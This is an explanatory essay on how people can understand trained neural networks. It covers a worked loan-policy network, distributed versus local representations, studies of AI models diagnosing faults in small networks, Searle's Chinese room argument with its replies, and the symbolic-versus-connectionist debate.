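# Understanding learned neural networks: probing distributed representations and inspecting explicit rules

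## Explicit rules and distributed representations

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with many numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the ones the builders want. The weights then hold what the network has learned, but they carry no labels. Many earlier artificial intelligence programs consisted of explicit rules, which are stored instructions such as "if A and B, then C" that people wrote and the program executed. A person can find out why a rule-based program reached a conclusion by tracing the rules that led to it. The builders of a neural network can see every weight, but they usually cannot trace an output this way. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) count all but the very simplest networks as black boxes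 in this sense. Interpretability is the study of what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Its mechanistic branch looks for the explanation in the representations and computations inside the network.

Whether people understand a network is a separate question from whether the network understands anything. People confuse the two because both questions use the word "understand". Someone who writes a chess program may know exactly how it works without believing that it understands chess, and people accept that a neighbour understands English while knowing almost nothing about the neighbour's neurons.

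### One loan policy, written twice

Suppose a lender decides on loans from three yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether the applicant has defaulted on a loan before, and whether someone will guarantee the new one. Two if-then rules settle every case, with refusal as the default:

- If the applicant has a steady income and no past default, approve.
- If the applicant has a past default and a guarantor, approve.

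These two rules form a symbolic system, one that computes directly on units that each stand for something, here an income, a default or a guarantor. Anyone who reads the rules can see the policy. Neither rule looks wrong by itself, but together they have an odd consequence that takes a little longer to notice. Someone with a guarantor and no income gets the loan only if they have defaulted on an earlier one.

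A small neural network can carry out the same policy. Write each fact as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and call them I (income), D (past default) and G (guarantor). The network has two units, A and B. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

A = max(0, 2I − D + G)

B = max(0, −I + 2D + G − 1)

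The network approves the loan if A + B is greater than 1.5. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Units at the same stage form a layer, and A and B form a hidden layer because they sit between the input and the output. The layer's activations make a vector, which here has two entries. For an applicant with an income, a past default and a guarantor, A is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 and B is −1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the activation vector is (2, 1). The sum is 3, which is greater than 1.5, so the network approves the loan.

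| Income | Past default | Guarantor | A | B | A + B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | approve |

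The decisions agree with the two rules in all eight cases, but nothing in the weights resembles either rule. A reader has to do the sums for every combination of facts to get the policy from the weights, and then look for a short description of the results. This is easy with three facts, but thirty facts have more than a billion combinations.

### Local and distributed representations

A network can use similar arithmetic and still be easy to interpret. Another network could compute max(0, I − D) in one unit and max(0, D + G − 1) in the other, and approve if the sum exceeds 0.5. It makes the same eight decisions, but each unit is active exactly when one of the two rules applies, so a reader could explain the network by labelling each unit with its rule. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls an encoding local when it gives each item its own unit. In a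 distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons, which makes clear that a code is distributed only relative to some list of concepts.

Relative to the lender's two rules, the first network's code is distributed, though only to the extent that two units allow. Unit A is active in five of the eight cases, two of them refusals, and no plain phrase describes what those five have in common. The decision corresponds to a direction in the plane where each activation vector is a point, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical. No cut-off on A alone separates approvals from refusals, since A is 0 for one approved applicant and two refused ones, and no cut-off on B alone works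 either. The diagonal direction, (1, 1), separates the two groups. Measuring a vector along a direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products, so (2, 1) measured along (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 = 3. Along this direction, the approved applicants lie at 2 or more and the refused ones at 1 or less.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, often as a direction of this kind in a space with thousands of dimensions, too many to plot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A layer can also lose information. An applicant with only a guarantor and one with an income and a past default both produce the vector (1, 0), so the hidden layer alone cannot show which of them has defaulted. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property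 from activations, could correctly predict whether an applicant has defaulted in at most seven cases out of eight.

Real networks get their weights from training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes the usual method. The weights start at random values. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, or far more often in today's models. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. Nothing in the procedure favours units that a person could label, and it usually produces distributed codes. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, had no unit for vowels or for consonants. Each category corresponded to a characteristic pattern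 across all the hidden units.

Distributed codes have advantages, which is one reason to expect them to persist. Hinton and colleagues calculated the gain in accuracy for a simple case, in which *n* units record the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions and each unit switches on when the point is within a distance *r* of the unit's centre. The number of positions the units can tell apart along a line is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). Larger, overlapping zones therefore give a finer code, and in six dimensions doubling *r* improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If each unit instead has its own small, separate zone, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units. The advantage disappears if too many points are present at once, because their patterns can no longer be told apart. Distributed codes also extend new knowledge to similar cases. A network that learns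 that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do too, because the patterns for the two animals overlap.

The drawback is that no single location stores any one item, since each connection contributes to many. This makes such a network subsymbolic by the philosopher David Chalmers's criterion, under which the basic computing units stand for nothing individually and meaning lies in patterns across them. Hinton and colleagues warned that even when a person sets the connections by hand, the designer's sense of understanding the network "can often be illusory" when its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

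Most current research concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation called attention lets each position collect information from other positions in the text, with weightings that the network computes afresh for each input. A block of ordinary units, built on the same plan as the loan network, then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector and do not replace it:

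new vector = old vector + contribution of attention + contribution of the units

Each layer thus produces one vector per token, so a model with 80 layers that reads 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 vectors. Because each vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, researchers can examine what each component added. Sometimes they can isolate a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out an identified part of a task. Barez and colleagues report that many individual units respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, which makes single units a poor guide to what the model represents.

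### Four things understanding can mean

People who say they understand a system may mean that they can predict its output on new cases, explain why it gave a particular output, find a fault in it, or repair the fault.

Prediction has the most settled test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They also suggested showing people the output and asking what would have to change for the model to give a different one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a variant in which the task is to predict the answer to an altered input after seeing an explanation of the original case. A person can pass such a test by noticing regularities in the model's past behaviour without knowing what produces them,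 so passing does not show that the person can explain the model's answers.

A fault is harder to find and repair in the network's weights than in the lender's rules. Deleting the words "and no past default" from the first rule makes the system approve applicants who have an income, a past default and no guarantor. Changing the weight that links past default to unit A from −1 to 0 has the same effect on the network in all eight cases. Anyone who knows the policy can spot the missing words, but a 0 among the weights looks no more suspicious than the −1 did. The repair is harder because the damaged network produces the vector (2, 0) both for an applicant with only an income, who should get the loan, and for one with only an income and a past default, who should not. No change to the final step can separate these two applicants, so the correction has to be made in the weights leading into the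 hidden layer.

*Mixed Signals* (2026) built this contrast into an experiment in which AI models had to repair small networks that read brain signals. The researchers planted one fault at a time. Two of the faults visibly change the weights, for example by multiplying a filter by 20. The other two swap the two outputs or the left and right electrodes, and the weights still look normal even though the network works incorrectly.

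AI systems have made it possible to score these abilities separately. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems about small networks. The model could write programs to analyse the weights but could run a network only 50 times. It identified the planted fault or altered feature in 89% of the diagnosis problems, produced a working repair in 61% of the repair problems, and passed 67% of the reading tasks, such as finding the largest output a network can give. The categories contain different problems, so these percentages do not reliably rank their difficulty. Among the repair problems, the model solved all 59 in which the weights alone determined the right answer, but only 25 of the 79 in which the repaired network had to perform well on real photographs the model had not seen.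 Knowing every weight was not enough to establish how the network would behave on those photographs.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested how much seeing the weights helps. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Given the raw weights and no tools, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found that two-value relationship in only one run out of three. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only predictions. Liu and Yang also reordered the hidden units of two small networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes every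 weight but not the function. The model's reading stayed the same. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, as those of the two loan networks do, and for questions about the function alone it can be enough to run the network on well-chosen cases. This result comes from small networks with few inputs, where well-chosen cases can cover the range of possible inputs. It also doesn't address how a network arrives at its answers, which the two loan networks do differently.

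A system can therefore be understandable in one respect but not in another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision after the fact without necessarily revealing the mechanism. Much later work starts from this distinction. Transparency can mean that a person can step through the whole computation in reasonable time, give each part an intuitive meaning, or prove things about the training procedure, such as that it always arrives at the same solution. The loan network meets the first condition but not the second, since anyone can do its sums in a minute but unit A has no meaning that fits in a phrase. A list of ten thousand rules may meet the second but not the first, because each rule is clear but the list is too long for anyone to grasp as a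 whole. Lipton concluded that neither rule-based systems nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Transparency does not guarantee that a system does its job, either. Lipton's example is American credit scoring, where FICO chose a simple statistical model partly because people can interpret it. Applicants can still raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits or opening new accounts, neither of which makes them better able to repay. Post-hoc explanations produced to satisfy an audience may come to sound plausible while misdescribing the decision. Lipton notes that people also give such explanations, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" to cover discrimination.

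The evidence on how well people can understand either kind of system comes from many different kinds of work. Philosophers have argued over what symbols and networks can mean, and engineers have spent decades maintaining large rule-based programs. Experimenters have tested how well people follow explicit rules, extracted rules from trained networks, and probed and altered activations. Other researchers have reverse-engineered the procedures that some networks learned, proved limits on what any explanation can provide, and asked auditors to look for faults whose location the researchers already knew.

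## The Chinese room argument

*Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), presents the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. The argument begins with a person who can read every rule in the program. Searle directed it at software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's software could answer such questions because it held a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers took this to mean that the computer literally understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view strong AI. He had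 no objection to weak AI, the use of programs as tools for studying the mind.

### The thought experiment and the axioms

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules about which characters to hand back. All the rules identify characters by shape alone. Searle does not know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the characters he hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program". With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

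Searle also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. From outside, his Chinese and English answers are equally good. But he understands only the English stories, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program for the Chinese ones. He concludes that if running the program does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it does not give a computer one either. The argument does not depend on the details of Schank's software, so he extended the conclusion to every possible program.

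The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false. Much depends on whether the processor, the program or something larger would do the understanding. Schank was inconsistent about this, attributing understanding to the computer in the title of one paper and to the program in its text.

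In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) restated the argument as a derivation from axioms. The argument relies on the difference between syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them) and semantics (what the symbols stand for).

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

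Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The room supports the third axiom, because the person in it has all of the syntax but none of the semantics. Searle still counted the brain as a machine that thinks, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon. Adding the premise that brains cause minds, he argued that such a machine would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's and could not get them just by running a program.

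The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese but objected that the third axiom assumes what Searle has to prove. Strong AI is the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols does produce meaning, so an argument against it cannot assume the opposite. They offered a parallel from the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A doubter could pump a magnet up and down in a dark room, see nothing, and conclude that electromagnetic forces are not sufficient for light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. In the same way, people may see no meaning in the Chinese room only because nobody yet knows what meaning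 consists of.

Searle answered that physicists can explain light by what the waves cause, whereas symbols as such can only cause the next step of the program. He also pointed out that the symbols fit any number of readings and that the rules favour none of them. In the room, he might treat the symbols as chess moves while an onlooker at the window treats them as stock-market predictions. Several critics covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy respond that a running program is more than syntax, because it is a physical machine whose states cause one another. David Chalmers parodied Searle's axioms: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. If these critics are right, the question is whether the right causes and effects can give a symbol its meaning.

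### The replies

Many critics grant that Searle would not understand Chinese in the room. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

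The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, finds a logical gap in both versions. The system may understand Chinese even if the person in the room doesn't, just as a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. The memorised version also needs the assumption that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can. Copeland's counterexample is a kidnapped man whose brain researchers have imprinted with a program for proving theorems in a branch of logic. The program occupies a small patch of tissue and sends its results straight to a screen. The man doesn't understand the proofs he sees there, although a part of him is producing them. Copeland concludes only that Searle's argument fails to show that the system lacks understanding. He doesn't claim that the system understands Chinese, and he doubts that Schank's software understood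 anything.

The virtual mind reply, a variant of the systems reply, holds that the running program might create a new mind, distinct from both Searle and the system as a whole. If someone asks in Chinese what the room's occupant had for breakfast, the answer will not describe Searle's breakfast. His failure to understand Chinese would then be irrelevant, since he would not be the one answering. But a program with no mind could also give a plausible answer. These replies block the inference that nothing understands Chinese because the operator doesn't, but they give no independent reason to think that any understanding is present. Searle raised much the same objection when he said that the systems reply begs the question.

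Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but think that a computer in a robot body, with cameras and limbs, could learn. Searle first observed that this gives up the claim that symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from a camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He knows neither fact, so the camera only gives him more symbols he does not understand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols by hand is the wrong causal link between a symbol and the world, and that the failure of this link does not show that every link would fail. He admitted, though, that nobody knew what the right links were. Many philosophers are sympathetic to some form of the robot reply, but it does not challenge Searle's conclusion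 about programs on their own.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed the same difficulty into the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a system's symbols can have meanings that belong to the system and don't depend on the people who interpret it. His illustration is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, so someone who knew no other language would never reach their meanings. Codebreakers do decipher unknown scripts, but they already have a language and a knowledge of the world to work from. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses and defining the rest in terms of those. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued that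 a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding.

According to the other-minds reply, people judge whether others understand by their behaviour, so a computer that passes the same tests deserves the same verdict. Searle replied that the issue is what people attribute to one another when they attribute understanding, not how they know it is there. He argued that understanding must be something other than computation and its outputs, since these can occur without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this answer may be too short. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not have favoured understanding, which makes it puzzling that people have it. Searle's position also means that no test of behaviour could detect whether understanding is present.

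The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering questions about a story. Searle responded by imagining a man who works a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close in a program written in English, and the answers come out at the end of the pipes. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, and concluded that the program copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to cause mental states. This answer has a weaker basis than his earlier ones because it relies on the intuition that plumbing does not understand anything, whereas in the original room Searle could report his own failure to understand. In a rival thought experiment that supports the reply, a disease destroys Otto's neurons one at a time, and surgeons replace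 each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio from the room. Otto's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to name the replacement at which he would stop understanding.

### The Chinese gym

Churchland and Churchland thought that the argument, even if sound, would not apply to neural networks, because a network turns one vector into another and does not follow rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers calls such networks subsymbolic. Searle responded with the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each person does the work of one unit or connection in a network, and together they return correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle concluded that the hall as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. He added that an ordinary computer can carry out any parallel computation one step at a time, so the person in the original room could do the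 network's work alone.

Three people could run the lender's small network in this way. Two would work out A and B from three numbers, and the third would add the results and check whether the total exceeded 1.5. None of them would need to know that the numbers concerned a loan. Churchland and Churchland estimated that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand connections each, so a gym that simulated one faithfully would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They noted that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. They thought the default assumption should be that a gym on that scale would think.

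Copeland rejects both inferences in the gym argument. The first is that the hall does not understand Chinese because no person in it does. This fails because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, as a company can sell pyjamas though its cleaner does not. The second is that a network does not understand Chinese because the hall simulating it does not. Searle himself often warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A simulation can lack properties that the real thing has, so the hall's failure to understand Chinese shows nothing about the network. Copeland allows one exception. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. But he thinks no crowd of people passing coloured tokens could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections.

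This second objection is weaker when the hall simulates one of today's language models than when it simulates a brain. A model is already arithmetic on a digital computer, and clerks with enough time could in principle do the same calculations. The first objection applies in both cases because it does not depend on what the hall simulates.

### Readable rules and missing meanings

Searle asked whether the system understands Chinese. His set-up also suggests, although he did not argue for this, that someone can read every rule of a system without understanding it. Searle stipulates that he understands the rules as well as any other native speaker of English. He can apply them, point to the rule behind any character he hands out, and work out in advance what the reply to a given question will be, but he cannot tell that the conversation is about a hamburger. Being able to read the rules is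 therefore not enough by itself to know what the symbols mean. This conclusion holds whether or not the system understands anything, because it needs only the premise that the operator cannot say what the characters mean, which defenders of the systems reply accept.

There are similar cases outside thought experiments. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person carries out by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator could produce a move such as "N–QB7" without knowing that the game was chess, or that it was a game at all. During the Second World War, Turing had written instructions for human "computers" working on German ciphers, who did not need to know what the procedures were for.

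The lender's rules show what a reader loses when the meanings are missing. Replace "steady income" with P, "past default" with Q, "guarantor" with R and "approve" with "print 1":

- If P and not Q, print 1.
- If Q and R, print 1.

A computer would run these rules exactly as before. From the rules alone, a reader can still predict the output in all eight cases and trace each one to a rule. The reader can also notice that when R holds and P does not, the output is 1 only if Q holds. This looks like a mistake only to someone who knows that Q is an earlier default and that lenders do not normally reward defaults. Finding the fault therefore also requires knowing what the symbols stand for and what the system is meant to do. Programmers usually supply that knowledge through the names they choose, though names can mislead.

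The inference has limits because a determined codebreaker with enough text might recover some of the meanings, even though Searle's set-up gives the operator no dictionary and no view of the world outside. The Chinese speakers outside know what the conversation is about but have never seen the rules. A full explanation of the room would combine their knowledge with the operator's.

Explaining the system would not require settling whether it understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes an early objection that the symbols in the room have meaning because they are Chinese writing. Searle answered that this meaning is derived, existing only in the minds of people who can read the characters. Derived meaning is enough for explaining the system. A note recording which character people use for "hamburger" helps the operator follow the conversation even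 if Searle is right and nothing in the room understands it.

### Language models in the room

Language models have revived the debate because they converse far better than Schank's software did, and because researchers can examine what happens inside them. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the writer Robert Wright argues that language models defeat Searle's argument. He says AI in 1980 arguably had syntax without semantics, but a language model gives each word a position in a space where words with related meanings lie close together. Wright illustrates this with two axes, one for how deadly an animal is and one for how fast. A rattlesnake sits at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Real models learn maps with thousands of dimensions. Wright's reply to the objection that such a map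 relates words only to other words is that newer models also accept images and can name an apple held up to a camera. He leaves consciousness aside and defines understanding as using information-processing structures that work like those human brains use to understand.

A follower of Searle can accept this description and still reject the conclusion. Suppose the rule book contains tables of coordinates. The person in the room can calculate that one squiggle lies 3.2 units from a second and 7.3 from a third, and use those distances to choose a reply, without learning that any of the three is an animal. Wright added the English labels on the axes. The camera supplies more numbers, as it did in the robot reply. Wright says the room is different because its manuals contain no map of meanings, but Searle placed no restriction on the program, so the manuals could hold a whole language model.

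Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a more detailed case in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites the different ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that correspond to facts, such as one between Michael Jordan and basketball, and the ability to track changes. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, so the model no longer has to memorise them separately.

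Their main example for the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. These observations show a correlation, which could exist even if the model did not use the feature. The developers therefore held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge.

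For the second tier, Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments that trace much of a model's recall of facts to its blocks of ordinary units. When the bridge feature is active, these blocks can add a feature for San Francisco. For the third tier, they cite "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly starts getting new cases right, usually as its internal workings become simpler. They add that models also rely on memorised text and shallow word statistics. They advise asking which kind of mechanism handles a given task rather than whether language models in general understand.

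These findings are evidence against the view that language models merely tally which words tend to follow which, the view Beckmann and Queloz set out to challenge. Searle's argument never depended on that view, since he thought that even a program copying every nerve firing in a brain would understand nothing. A follower of Searle can reply that the bridge feature is a pattern of numbers, and that researchers identified it by comparing it with texts and pictures they already understood. Strengthening the feature changes the output, but so would changing a rule in the room. On this view, even elaborate internal structure is only syntax.

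Searle could reinterpret his symbols as chess moves because nothing tied them to anything outside the room. A feature that responds to photographs of a bridge, responds to descriptions of it in many languages and turns conversations towards it is much harder to reinterpret, because a chess interpretation would have to account for all of those regularities. Beckmann and Queloz draw on theories in which playing such a role is part of what makes an internal state represent something. They also cite the argument that training selects states for what they do, which gives the states a function and makes it possible for them to be wrong. A follower of Searle has to deny that any of this amounts to meaning. But then no discovery about a model's computations could count as evidence of understanding, and the argument applies equally to every program, good or bad. Someone who accepts the theories has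 already rejected the third axiom and can use the findings to compare models or tasks, but the findings cannot settle whether the axiom is true.

The Chinese room argument cannot settle whether a program understands. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect and that he understands nothing, then leaves readers to judge the result by intuition, which may be unreliable. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that people see no understanding in the room partly because it runs so slowly, just as they see no light from a slowly moving magnet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether the argument is sound, more than four decades after it was published. Both sides agree on everything the room would output, so no measurement of a system's behaviour can decide between them. Researchers can test how well people predict or repair a network without resolving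 this dispute.

The inference about readable rules also rests on the imagined room, so it shows only that it is possible to know every rule of a system without knowing what the system is about. Finding out how often this happens with real programs would require observing the people who work with them.

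## The debate between symbolic and connectionist theories

While philosophers were answering Searle's argument, which treats all programs alike, people who built models of the mind were arguing about the level at which thinking can be explained. Supporters of symbolic theories believed that concepts, such as "elephant" or "past tense", were enough for a complete explanation. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, mostly thought that a complete explanation needed numbers that have no meaning individually. Both camps were theorising about people, but their positions also apply to artificial networks. If a network can be completely described in terms of concepts, someone could in principle write down rules that explain everything it does.

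### Physical symbol systems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, stated the symbolic position in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a brain, computer or other machine that builds and transforms structures made of symbols. Newell and Simon proposed that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By this they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to behave intelligently.

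As Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, explains, a symbol in this sense stands for something and is atomic, so it can combine with other symbols but has no meaningful parts of its own. A program in LISP, a language long popular in artificial intelligence, might describe a circus like this:

(CIRCUS (NUMBER-OF-PERFORMERS 23) (ELEPHANT CLYDE) (LOCATION BIG-TOP))

As with the lender's rules, the names make no difference to the computer, and a programmer could replace ELEPHANT with APPLE throughout. Newell and Simon accepted this. They held that a symbol can designate anything and that its use in the program determines what it designates. If their hypothesis is true, all thinking can be described exactly in terms of concepts, because its steps are operations on symbols for those concepts.

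### The subsymbolic hypothesis

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) set out the opposing view, beginning with the rules that people follow consciously. Societies put laws and scientific principles into words so that many people can consult them, check one another's conclusions and apply them with little experience. A physics student works through such rules one step at a time, and a symbolic program is a natural model of this process. An experienced physicist often sees the answer without going through the steps, and native speakers rarely consult a grammar. Smolensky proposed that their intuition works differently from the unconscious rule-following that symbolic theorists had assumed.

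On his account, the state of the intuitive system is a vector of activations that change according to numerical equations, and each concept is a pattern in a distributed code. He concluded that a complete, formal and precise description is generally practicable only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. This is because the equations specify how units affect one another, so an analyst has to calculate how the patterns interact, and can usually do so only approximately.

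Smolensky compared symbolic and subsymbolic models to classical and quantum mechanics. Engineers can rely on Newton's laws for bridges and cannonballs even though quantum mechanics gives the exact account. Similarly, he expected symbolic rules to describe conscious rule-following fairly precisely but intuition only roughly.

Smolensky had to reject the claim that a good network model merely implements a symbolic program which already gives an exact and complete account of the behaviour. If that were so, he wrote, his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat". The dispute is not about hardware, since ordinary computers run neural networks and an engineer can wire a network to do the work of an ordinary computer.

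### The English past tense

Symbolic and connectionist theorists argued for decades about how children learn the English past tense. Werner (2004), in lecture notes on cognitive psychology, describes how children often begin with the correct "took", later say "taked" or "tooked", and finally return to "took". The traditional explanation is that the child has learned a rule, "add -ed", and applies it too widely until they have learned the exceptions well. The errors seem to support this explanation, since children are unlikely to have heard "tooked" from adults.

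Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, agreed that rules are useful for describing what speakers will and won't say, but built a network that produced past tenses without a stored rule. According to *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012), a lecture from the University of Edinburgh, the model had no list of words and no hidden units. It mapped the sound of a verb to the sound of its past tense. Each of its 460 input units stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and the verb "go" was a large pattern across these units. Every input unit was connected to each of the 460 output units, giving 211,600 weights. During training, the network made some of the errors that children make, and by the end it got many regular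 and irregular verbs right. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the rules linguists write may be no more than convenient approximations to what the weights do.

Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique of the network in 1988. Because the network received only sounds, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". It could also learn patterns that no human language uses. Pinker and Prince traced its childlike errors to how its builders had trained it, first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. They argued that children's vocabularies do not change so abruptly when the errors begin. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, described the network as a machine for estimating how strongly the sound of a verb's ending correlates with each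 form of the past tense. They thought Pinker and Prince had much the stronger case in arguing that children must be doing more than this.

Later comparisons did not settle which kind of system was better. A program that learned decision trees did better than the existing networks on unfamiliar verbs, and then a redesigned network did better than the program. These results show what each kind of system can learn from a list of verbs, but they are weak evidence of whether a child has a stored rule, because systems with and without such a rule can both produce "walked".

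If a program stores "add -ed" separately from a list of exceptions, deleting the rule would stop it from producing "walked" but not "went". The network has no separate rule to delete, since many of the same weights contribute to both verbs. "Add -ed" describes the network's behaviour fairly well, even though the network doesn't use that rule to produce it.

### Computing on meanings or below them

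Chalmers distinguished symbolic from subsymbolic systems by comparing the basic units a system computes on with the basic units people interpret as carrying meaning. These are the same in a symbolic system, whereas a subsymbolic system computes on units finer than any that carry meaning.

A neural network can be symbolic or subsymbolic. A network that gives each concept its own unit counts as symbolic, because the units that take part in the arithmetic also stand for the concepts. The loan network with one hidden unit for each of the lender's rules is therefore symbolic. The network with hidden units A and B is subsymbolic in its hidden layer, at least relative to those rules, even when it runs on an ordinary computer.

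A LISP program might store the symbol ELEPHANT as eight bits, none of which means anything alone. Chalmers argued that this does not make the program subsymbolic, because it always handles the bits together as an arbitrary label, and any other eight would work as well. In a distributed pattern, each unit has its own effects. Swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" in a trained network would therefore disrupt it, and adjusting the weights to compensate would interfere with the other patterns. Chalmers added a stricter condition, matching Smolensky's hypothesis, that a system is truly subsymbolic only if nobody could redescribe it as computing on symbols at any higher level.

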